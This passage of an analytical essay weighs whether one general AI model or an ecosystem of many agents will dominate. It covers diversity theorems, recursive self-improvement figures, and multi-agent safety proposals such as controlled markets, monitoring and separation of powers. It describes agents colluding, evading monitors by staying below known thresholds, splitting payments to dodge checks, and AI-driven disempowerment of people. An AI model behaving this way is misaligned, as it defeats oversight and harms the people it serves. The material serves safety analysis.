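The mathematician Abigail Thompson made this her main complaint in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She argued that the theorem, once corrected, amounts to little more than its assumptions: a group that contains every solver beats many copies of one solver who sometimes fails. In Page's own example, an employer picks two hundred people from thousands of applicants, but a real employer can't hire copies of the same person. Thompson also found that the theorem fails if two solutions have the same value, because solvers can move back and forth between them without improving. Requiring every solution to have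 a different value fixes this error.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which doesn't depend on copies. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value from 0 to 100. Each solver had three step lengths, none longer than 20, and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. The ten best solvers together reached 93.5 on average, and ten random ones reached 96.1. Thompson reproduced the effect but attributed it to randomness, which often helps algorithms. When she chose teams to maximise diversity by Hong and Page's measure, those teams did worse than the median random team.

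Singer has defended the result, and the diversity explanation has some merit. Hong and Page's measure of diversity is crude because it treats a solver with steps 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from one with 9, 5 and 6, although both try the same three steps. Counting how many different steps a team can try makes more sense. In the sample run that Thompson printed, the ten best solvers had 10 different step lengths among them, while the ten random solvers had 19. A team stops only where none of its steps leads higher, so the random team had fewer places to get stuck.

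But a single solver with all 20 steps would have no more places to get stuck than that team. The simulation limits every solver to three steps, and a large general model with many methods may not have a comparable limit. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the simulation models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't reliably show whether or when it does.

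According to Singer and Garzino Demo, Hong and Page proved that diverse groups "can be expected to outperform expert groups" on hard enough problems, but the theorem is weaker than that. Singer and Garzino Demo's historical cases don't depend on it, and neither does the other research they cite on how scientific communities settle on answers too early.

A good test would give a team of different models and a team of copies of the best model the same computing budget and the same unsolved research problems. If the copies made as much progress, the differences between the models would add nothing. A run of major discoveries by one model working alone would also count against the argument.

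### A proof for systems of agents?

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) claim to have a mathematical case that systems of specialised agents are a better route to artificial general intelligence (AGI) than one ever larger model. Three of them also worked on a platform for hosting millions of agents, described in *Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Both papers appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats another when averaged over all possible tasks. The theorem can't favour many models over one, because a system that routes tasks to specialists is also a learning method.

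The first of the two remaining arguments, which Liao and colleagues call the Average Trap, is about a model that has to serve conflicting tasks. If the model has a single adjustable number, and one task needs it to be 2 while another needs 8, training for both settles on 5, which suits neither. In general, the penalty is larger the further the shared setting is from each task's ideal, and the more sharply errors rise away from that ideal.

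This proves that a compromise performs worse if the tasks need different settings. But a network with billions of parameters may have one setting that suits them all, in which case it loses no performance. In the second part of their case, Liao and colleagues assume a model with practically unlimited parameters, which is the kind most likely to have such a setting.

The second part is about data. They treat each input as a point in a D-dimensional space, but assume that each task's inputs lie on their own surface of only d dimensions. With N examples, the single model's error then shrinks as N^(−1/D) and a specialist's as N^(−1/d). If D is 20 and d is 2, halving the error takes about a million times as much data for the single model and four times as much for the specialist. They call this an exponential advantage. Both errors follow power laws in N, but the extra data the single model needs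 grows exponentially with the gap between D and d.

Nearly all of that advantage comes from the assumption that the single model has to learn the whole 20-dimensional space. But the paper says that no real input falls in the empty space between the surfaces. A general model that learned to ignore that space would have much the same advantage, and the paper doesn't show that a general model can't learn to do so.

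The specialists also need a router to identify which surface an input lies on. Liao and colleagues first assume near-perfect routing, then estimate how routing errors grow with the number of agents, K. They conclude that there is a best number of agents, because too few lose specialisation and too many make routing errors more likely. But the term in their formula that should fall as K rises is proportional to K, so the formula as written favours a single agent. Presumably they mean that dividing the inputs more finely gives each specialist an easier task, but the formula leaves that out.

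They extend the result to agents that pass work along a network, where the total error depends on how much each agent amplifies or reduces the errors it receives. Over four handovers, an error grows to about five times its original size if each agent increases it by half, and shrinks to about 6 percent if each agent halves it. They recommend placing critics after long chains and verification before critical decisions. This advice is sensible regardless of the rest of their argument, but the claimed superiority over a single model still depends on the assumption about dimensions.

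The mathematics also does not require separate models. Liao and colleagues count the success of mixture-of-experts models as support for their premise, but Singer and Garzino Demo do not count such models as "many". If specialised sections within one network provide most of the gain, a company can sell that network as one general model.

Researchers could test the Average Trap by training one model on a growing list of unrelated tasks, training specialists on the same total amount of data, and comparing the results. Liao and colleagues predict that the general model will fall further behind as the list grows. If the general model's results on each task held steady or improved, the trap would not matter in practice. Failures of existing multi-agent systems are a weaker test, because Liao and colleagues blame them on bad design. Unless they say beforehand which designs are good, they could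 explain any failure this way.

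## The case that one general model will absorb the rest

On the single-model view, each new general model takes over work that specialised models, surrounding software and people used to do. Someone who holds this view can accept that small specialised models are cheaper for many jobs today, but expects that to change as general models take over more of those jobs. The case draws on several writers, most of whom were making a narrower point, so their conclusions alone don't establish that one model will do most of the work.

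### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. In the short term, researchers get the best results by building in what people already know about a problem. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the hand-built ones.

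Sutton gives computer chess as an example. Most researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, but the system that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. These researchers complained that brute force might have won this time but was not a general strategy.

Something similar has happened with language models. Users once got better answers by telling a model to work step by step, or by writing code that made it draft, criticise and redraft. Developers then trained "reasoning models" to work through a problem at length without that help. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models. The report supports Sutton only indirectly, because it is about the pace of progress, but it fits the idea that techniques first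 built around a model are later absorbed into it and work better there.

If this continues, one model could eventually read the insurer's whole burst-pipe claim file, look up the policy, work out the $15,000 limit and decide whether the plumber's remark about corrosion matters. The insurer could then delete the router, the extraction step and most of its prompts.

Sutton's lesson is about methods, though, and a general method can produce a specialised system. The program that beat Kasparov ran on special hardware and could only play chess. Networks that forecast the weather or predict the shapes of proteins learn from data, as Sutton recommends, but they can't answer general questions. The case for a single model also requires that learning many tasks together works better than learning each one separately. Language models are good evidence of this for text and code, but there is less reason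 to expect it for weather forecasting.

Some software is also kept outside the model on purpose. The insurer's payment cap is in code, where a persuasive letter can't change it, and that protection is still useful when the model becomes more skilful. The policy records also have to stay outside because they change every day. The insurer still has to decide what a model may do with the skills it absorbs.

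### Why tools might lose to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern responds to a proposal to keep AI safe by building only "tool AIs", which answer questions and make predictions but leave every action to a person. Gwern argues that these tools would be less intelligent, as well as less useful, than "agent AIs", which act on their own.

The argument is that agents are more useful than tools because they don't have to wait for a person. They are also said to be more intelligent, because a system that has learned to choose actions can also choose which data to study, which experiment to run, when to look something up and how long to think. Suppose a manufacturer asks why its heat pumps fail in winter. A tool analyses the readings it receives, while an agent notices that there are none from the coldest nights, orders a test in a cold chamber, and has better evidence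 a week later.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post, makes what its author calls a somewhat weaker argument. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan that uses the resources available, one of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let the AI run things. AI companies are also trying to make their systems act more independently because their users want it, as *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out.

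One objection to Gwern's argument is that most of a system's ability comes from training a very large model to predict existing data, and that only a small addition makes it an agent. Defenders of the argument answer that the addition can be small because the model has already learned much about being an agent from text by people, who plan and act. Both sides expect agents to be useful, but they disagree about where the ability comes from.

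If Gwern is right, Drexler's open agency has a serious problem, because a company that makes its directors choose every plan would lose to one that doesn't. This is much less of a problem for an ecosystem, because the argument is as consistent with a thousand different agents from a hundred companies as it is with one agent.

### What gets lost between steps

When one part of a system hands work to another, it has to select what to pass on, usually without information about what the next part will need. For example, the small model in the insurer's system might extract "burst pipe, 14 January" from the plumber's report and leave out a sentence about a joint he had repaired in the same place last spring. If the large model receives only the extracted fields, it can't connect the repair with the corrosion. The $48 refund became $4,800 in a similar way, because the model dropped the unit.

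Information theory gives an exact version of this. If a decision-maker sees only a summary of a file, no amount of work on the summary can recover what it left out. The best possible decision from the summary is at most as good as the best from the whole file. Ngo had a similar worry about splitting up the work on his essay.

But real models don't make the best possible decision. A model may miss a sentence on page 200 of a long file but notice it in a one-page summary. On a long job, a single model loses context too, because it runs out of room for its notes and has to summarise them. An operator can avoid some of a team's losses by giving every model the whole file, but this costs more. How much a team loses varies with the task.

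People also withhold context deliberately. The insurer may want a second model to assess the claim without seeing the first one's conclusion. In an open ecosystem, the homeowner's assistant shouldn't tell the insurer the lowest sum she would accept, even if both sides use the same model. Giving everyone the same model would not combine their information unless the owners of that information agreed to pool it.

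### How AI research could speed itself up

The remaining argument, which would matter most if correct, is that a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull so far ahead that its general model would beat everyone else's specialised models at the tasks they were built for.

For progress to keep speeding up without more people or chips, each improvement has to speed up research by more than enough to make up for the next one being harder to find. Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its training methods in a year, and the next doubling takes twice as much research. That doubling will take eight months if the better models let the company do three times as much research per year, but sixteen months if they let it do only one and a half times as much.

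Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level. The computation needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 by 2026. Now suppose efficiency rises by 1 percent, with the number of researchers and the supply of chips held fixed, and define:

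- *a*: the percentage change in the rate of new improvements that comes directly from having better algorithms to build on;
- *b*: the percentage rise in AI capability;
- *c*: the percentage rise in the rate of new improvements for each 1 percent rise in capability.

Progress then accelerates by itself if *a* + *b* × *c* > 1. The threshold is 1 because efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate only if new improvements increase in proportion to it. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* has been well below 1, so steady progress has needed more and more research. AI adds the *b* × *c* term, because better algorithms make better models and better models find better algorithms.

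Eth and Davidson, in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, also examined whether automated AI research would cause a "software intelligence explosion", meaning runaway progress from better software alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite the report as evidence that past software progress would not have met the condition for such an explosion without an additional feedback loop. The case for an explosion therefore depends on how much AI contributes to research.

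Cunningham and colleagues estimate that contribution using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They assume that training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so that 15 percent more research effort eventually produces about 15 percent more efficiency. Raising a model's score by one point also takes roughly a 15 percent gain in efficiency. So each extra point has to increase research productivity by at least 15 percent to be enough to produce the next one.

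Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent a point. The engineers probably overestimated the gain, and they were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising, so an average over more than a year may understate the current one.

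Acceleration could also start and then stop. If training has two stages that each use half the computation, and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth, training as a whole still needs about half as much computation as before. Experiments need chips, and AI may be bad at choosing which experiments to run. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, that they don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

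### What Anthropic's figures show

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

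That figure measures a share of the work, not how much faster the work goes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can take a larger part in research without starting a process in which each improvement feeds the next. Anthropic estimated the speedup in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate was that research was going at least 1.5 times as fast, which is not enough to establish a doubling.

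Outside researchers from METR soon produced a higher figure, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main result, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and they tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

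The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. The tests mostly cover tasks with clear answers. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* also reports METR's caveat that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

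Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. Those using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had said about an earlier model a few months before. In May METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey, partly because people find it hard to judge such gains accurately. A real doubling of research productivity would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition if the newer model scored at most about four points higher than the earlier one. But the staff were judging only their own work, and research depends on other things too.

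A doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration will sustain itself, since a one-time gain in productivity could also double the pace. But it makes the feedback argument harder to dismiss than it was a year ago. It also complicates Gwern's argument, because most of the speed-up so far has come from researchers who use the models as assistants and remain in control. METR did see signs, though, that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

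### Would the leader pull away?

Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart, and progress becomes twice as fast. The second company is still six months behind, but those six months now contain twice as much progress. Cunningham and colleagues warn that in this way, small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in capability and power.

One company can end up far ahead, though, only if its rivals can't copy what it learns. Anthropic evidently thinks they could. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Rivals are also automating their own research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading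 American laboratory will have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of AI workers within a year or two. If they all speed up together, the lead may keep passing from one company to another.

A large lead in AI research might not carry over to everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A model could be far better than all others at these tasks and still be worse at assessing water damage than a small model an insurer has trained on twenty years of its own claims.

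AI laboratories have made bold statements about automated research. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both statements are about who will build the next models, not whether everyone will use the same one.

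### One model, many copies

Arguments about a runaway leader often use Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the most important features of its domain. It could be a world government, a dictatorship or a powerful AI.

A single model that serves everyone is different from a singleton. Two hostile countries could use copies of the same model to plan against each other, so one model could serve everyone without creating a singleton. A world government would be a singleton even if its ministries ran on thousands of different specialised models. A company that got far enough ahead might try to turn its lead into control of the world, but that would take more than having the most popular model.

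A single model can also run as many agents. According to a summary by Longport, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the computing resources used to train a powerful model could later run millions of copies of it, which could work separately or together like teams of people. This already happens on a smaller scale at Anthropic. Mint reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's monitoring software checked each action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000.

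Copies of a model start with the same trained parameters, but their instructions, information and permissions can differ. If the homeowner and the insurer use the same model, the homeowner's copy tries to get a larger payment and the insurer's copy tries to avoid overpaying. The two can bargain, misunderstand each other or settle on a bad deal. They form a multi-agent system in which nobody is in charge of both copies, because they have different owners.

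Under the single-model view, models will become more alike, though the number of agents may keep growing. In ten years the insurer might run fifty copies of one general model, each with its own permissions, alongside a coded payment limit and an adjuster who signs the decision. This would still be a compound system, but without the small model trained to read plumbers' reports.

Companies could test this view whenever a better general model comes out. If it is right, they should be able to remove routers, extraction steps and elaborate prompts without getting worse results, and they should use specialised models less, even those whose owners have valuable private data. If each new general model still works much better alongside specialised models, it is not absorbing them, however capable it has become.

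## The case that the ecosystem itself must be made safe

Most methods for making AI safe assume that a company will build one very capable model and can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think general ability may instead first appear in a network of agents with many owners. There would then be no single system to test and no single developer who could delay its release. Testing each agent would still be useful, but it would not show what the agents do together.

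### How a network could become generally capable

Tomašev and colleagues use a financial report as their example. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and net income from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to find trends, and agent A combines the results. Together they can produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone. A single current agent with a search tool and a way to run code could probably do all of this, so the example explains how abilities combine but isn't evidence that networks will remain more capable than single agents.

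For the network to count as AGI, the same thing would have to happen across nearly all the tasks people can do. How quickly that happens depends partly on the cost of using agents. If connecting a new agent stays expensive, the network will remain sparse. If shared protocols such as MCP and A2A bring the cost close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards. The change could also be sudden, because the necessary skills might be spread across separate agents until somebody releases an orchestrator that is much better at dividing tasks and finding the right agent for each part. Agents might even manage without an orchestrator by buying skills from one another.

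Tomašev and colleagues describe a mature agent economy in which people mainly direct and check the work. They also consider a network that sets its own goals and hires people only for jobs it can't do, such as visiting a flooded kitchen. They would still call such a network patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense. The two cases differ in who sets the goals, so counting the people involved wouldn't distinguish them.

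People might not notice when patchwork AGI arrives. Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. They would also look for a stable, closely connected cluster of agents, which they call an "intelligence core". But to show that no member could have solved a problem alone, somebody would have to test every member, and owners may copy, change or delete their agents first. Ability might also grow without crossing any clear threshold, in which case observers could only follow the trend.

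### How agents fail together

A network can do harm without being generally capable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts multi-agent failures by what the agents are trying to do and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it. Two self-driving cars may both try to clear the road for an ambulance and block it instead, because one learned to pull over to the right and the other to the left. Hammond and colleagues produced this failure in a simulation with language models.

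Conflict here includes any case where agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Suppose the homeowner's agent and the insurer's agent could settle the burst-pipe claim today for $14,000. Both hold out for a better deal, and after six months of fees the homeowner is left with $12,000 and the insurer has spent $16,000. Each agent may have followed its owner's instructions perfectly, so making every agent loyal to its owner doesn't prevent conflict.

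Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. If three builders' agents all learn that high estimates are more profitable, homeowners and insurers lose money, even if nobody told the agents to fix prices and they never exchanged a message. Collusion would also undermine safety schemes that rely on AI systems to check one another, such as Drexler's.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and predicting one another. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is better at gaining at others' expense. Some theorists hope that copies of one model would avoid conflict by predicting one another's choices, but the same ability could help them collude.

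They also list seven factors that make these failures more likely:

- *Information asymmetries:* the builder's agent knows about a corroded joint and the insurer's agent doesn't.
- *Network effects:* a small change in one agent, or in who deals with whom, changes how the whole group behaves.
- *Selection pressures:* owners keep the agents that get the best deals, and those may be the ones that bluff.
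- *Destabilising dynamics:* two pricing agents keep reacting to each other until the price makes no sense.
- *Commitment and trust:* agents miss a good deal because neither can make a promise that the other can rely on.
- *Emergent agency:* a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has, as in patchwork AGI.
- *Multi-agent security:* a malicious message that takes over one agent can spread to others.

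Most of these apply to people and companies too. Hammond and colleagues say they leave out nearly all the benefits of having many agents, such as robustness and more widely shared gains. Their list helps a designer look for problems, but it can't show that an ecosystem would be more dangerous overall than a single model.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should deal with one another inside controlled markets, protected by four layers of defence: the market's own rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They don't expect any one layer to be enough. If each layer missed one dangerous event in ten, and the misses were unrelated, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. If every layer missed the same events, because the same trick worked against all of them, one in ten would still get through. They acknowledge that the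 proposal therefore depends on the layers failing in different ways.

The market's rules would make harmful behaviour expensive. Suppose many agents share a database, and one uploads text that is 95 percent the same as existing entries. This makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so the agent would pay a high fee, while an agent that added new and checkable information would pay little. Someone would have to decide what counts as useful for each database, since duplicates are sometimes worth having. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would put up a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI judge found malice or negligence. Deposits tie up money, which favours rich owners, and they give dishonest owners a reason to fool the judge. The market would also have circuit breakers that slow or stop trading when activity passes a danger threshold, though a false alarm would disrupt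 honest work too.

Each agent would also have to meet safety standards before it could enter the market. It would need a certificate of resistance to attack, which its owner would renew as the tests improved. Authorised overseers must be able to stop the agent and every sub-task it has passed to other agents, so the market needs a record of these handovers. Separate software can control where an agent's data may go. This prevents an agent that falls for a malicious instruction from sending out a customer's bank details, but it also blocks the agent from sending them for a good reason that nobody foresaw.

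These checks take time and computing power, so agents that skip them will be faster and cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents could charge more. But buyers would have to believe the certificate is worth the extra money, which is difficult when nobody can estimate a complicated task's risks beforehand.

Monitoring software would map which agents deal with each other and look for clusters that might be turning into an intelligence core. Trained human inspectors would investigate the alarms and could intervene. The monitors would have to see a great deal of private business. They would also keep some of their thresholds secret, because agents can learn to stay just below a known limit. Honest companies would therefore not know what might trigger a halt.

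Collusion would be especially hard to police. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in simulated markets, cites a review by Idowu and colleagues that lists several unsolved problems. Investigators have to work out which agent was responsible, even though agents can change identity and adapt to detection methods. Investigators also have to tell harmful collusion from useful cooperation.

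Regulation would add legal and financial pressure from outside. Courts could hold a group of agents liable as a whole, as they do with a company, instead of dividing the blame among its members. But unlike a company, a loose network may have no assets or address. Once insurers had enough data on past losses to set prices, they could charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover the worst. Regulators could also limit how much computing power one group of agents may control, though this would hold back some groups that had grown only because they were good at their work.

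### Inside and outside the market

All of this requires a boundary around the market. Tomašev and colleagues would separate it from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through approved channels, and people would check payments and other outputs before they took effect. But a market that settles insurance claims has to send money outside that boundary to be useful. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "leakage problem" and don't claim to have solved it.

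If agents settle 200,000 claims a day and a person needs three minutes to check each payment, checking them all would take 10,000 hours a day, or 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts. The insurers could check only payments above $5,000, but then an agent could split a large payment into small ones.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with narrow uses, where insulation seems feasible. A market for water-damage claims, for example, can have a fixed list of payees and a firm limit on each payment. Agents that will do any job for anyone are much harder to insulate, and a network of those agents is the most likely to become patchwork AGI.

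Somebody would also have to run the market. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts systems of agents by who can govern them. It describes systems with one operator, open ecosystems with nobody in charge, and shared markets, where companies can agree on joint tests, common incident reports and a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final.

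Most of the four-layer proposal needs a shared market, which a platform company, an industry body or a public agency could run. The operator would control the register of identities and the reputation scores, and could stop trading. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture these controls. A platform company with its own agents in the market would have a reason to favour them.

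Many agents already work outside any such market. OpenClaw, open-source software released in January 2026, lets people run agents that check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems on the open web. Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. A company can limit its own agents to a few harmless actions, or join voluntary systems that track identities and reputations.

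Voluntary systems are easy to cheat. One agent can register under four names, use three of them to praise the fourth, and then do business under that one. Linking every agent to a verified person would expose this, but nobody can require that on the open internet. Tomašev and colleagues want to map dealings among agents there, but Reid and colleagues say the infrastructure to do so doesn't exist yet.

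Agents outside the market avoid its fees, deposits and insurance. To bring them in, the market's operator has to control something they need, plausibly payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase. In principle, a card network could refuse agents that have no safety certificate. That would bring many agents under the rules but also give a few payment companies considerable power over who can trade.

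Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, would instead build the controls into each task. Ruan objects to letting one agent plan its work, carry it out and judge the result, and proposes a separation of powers like that in a constitution. For the water-damage claim, one agent would set the terms, including the $15,000 limit, another would settle the claim within those terms, and a third would check the result before any payment. A blockchain would record the rules and the agents' actions, and agents that broke the rules would lose a deposit.

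This design has the advantage of checking before payment, whereas market-wide monitoring might find the problem only afterwards. But it requires paying for extra agents on every task, and it fails if the agents collude or make the same mistake. Ruan's main example, a system for settling payments across borders, is a design with no results from real use. The paper is a working draft that has not been peer reviewed, and Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose blockchain and digital token the design uses. Ruan argues that common rules would remove the advantage agents get from skipping safety checks. That would be true among agents that join, but outsiders could still gain by skipping the checks.

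### Losing influence without a failure

The markets and checks are meant to stop agents that make mistakes, cheat or conspire. Some researchers also worry that competition could gradually remove people from the ecosystem even if its agents do more or less what their owners ask.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that helps managers, and then let it manage. Those that keep people in charge fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, faster than banks and regulators can follow. The companies also sell excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people realise the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Eventually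 the companies use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need but machines don't.

Critch then changes the details so that software replaces the engineers before the managers, or the banks automate and keep up, but the result is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, no matter who is in front. Likewise, fixing or shutting down one AI system wouldn't help much if competition pushed another into its place. Critch wants better-behaved agents, but he thinks people also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

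Other alignment researchers have objected that the story still needs AI systems that don't do what their owners want. A company run by a loyal AI could produce as much as any other and give the proceeds to its shareholders, who would still want food and breathable air. A loyal AI chief executive would also warn the board of the danger. But the board might have told it to stop asking for approval, because the meetings slowed the company down and its rivals had already dropped them. The boards might all prefer to slow down together and still fail to agree on it. This answer makes the early part of the story believable. It is harder to see why loyal systems would let their owners run out of water, so the ending probably needs AI systems whose goals have drifted far from what people want.

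*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains more fully how people could lose influence. People influence the economy and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, boycotts and strikes, but the paper argues that more of their influence comes from being needed. Wages have made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even autocrats a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content.

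If AI does the work and a state lives on taxes from AI companies, the state has less need to listen to its citizens. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people live comfortably but have less and less control over the economy, from a severe one, in which people can't afford land, energy or food.

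People could still own the AI companies, or receive a share of the profits through the state. Ownership would keep some people's preferences in control, though possibly those of very few. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners may not be able to follow what their systems do, and that redistribution depends on governments that no longer need their citizens. They concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing this.

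Controlled markets wouldn't prevent agents from replacing people either. Agents with verified identities and honest records could replace people as thoroughly as dishonest ones, and might do it sooner because companies would be more willing to trust them with the work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out most of what societies do. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would slow it down. Jedlička expects people to organise, countries to take different paths, and fear of AI to change events before the technology does, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. He thinks a smooth slide into powerlessness, without serious conflict, is unlikely.

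Some historical evidence supports him, but his example of military technology also supports the other side. As he points out, people chose to build nuclear weapons, but their success then drew more money and scientists into weapons research. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that companies and states would weaken it as they came to need people less.

The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. A strike works while employers still need the strikers, so people would have to resist before AI could replace most of them. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. If that is right, people would have the least reason to protest when protest would be most effective. Jedlička would answer that people also act on what they expect to happen, and many already expect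 to lose their jobs.

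## Does a combination of models beat the best single model?

A combination of models is only worthwhile if it beats its best member given the same amount of computation, and many published studies don't test this. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 percent on a test, and together they score 78. That is above their average of 70, but the best model alone would have done better. If they instead write nine answers between them and score 83, they beat the best model's single attempt, but that model might also have reached 83 with nine attempts.

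Studies of "teams" also mix up the benefits of dividing work with the benefits of combining different models. Many teams consist of copies of one model, which can share the work and check one another but all have the same training. Their successes are evidence for dividing work, but don't show that different models complement each other.

### One agent against a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, since revised), written mostly by researchers at Google, reports the largest controlled comparison so far. It covers 260 configurations, each combining one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with one of six benchmarks and one of five ways to organise the work. The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest. Every configuration used the same prompts and tools. To keep total computation similar, a single agent got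 more rounds of reasoning than each member of a team.

Besides the single agent, there were four kinds of team, in the main experiment always copies of one model:

- *Independent:* three agents work alone, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- *Centralised:* an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds.
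- *Decentralised:* three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- *Hybrid:* an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message one another.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
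| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8 percent is a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent of tasks, and −70.0 percent is a fall from 56.8 to 17.0. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3 percent. The command-line and software benchmarks had only 20 tasks each, so the small differences there mean little.

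The financial questions had parts that agents could work on separately. A single agent searched the news, then the company filings, and followed one lead at a time without searching widely enough. In a centralised team, one agent read regulatory news, another read filings and a third assessed the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

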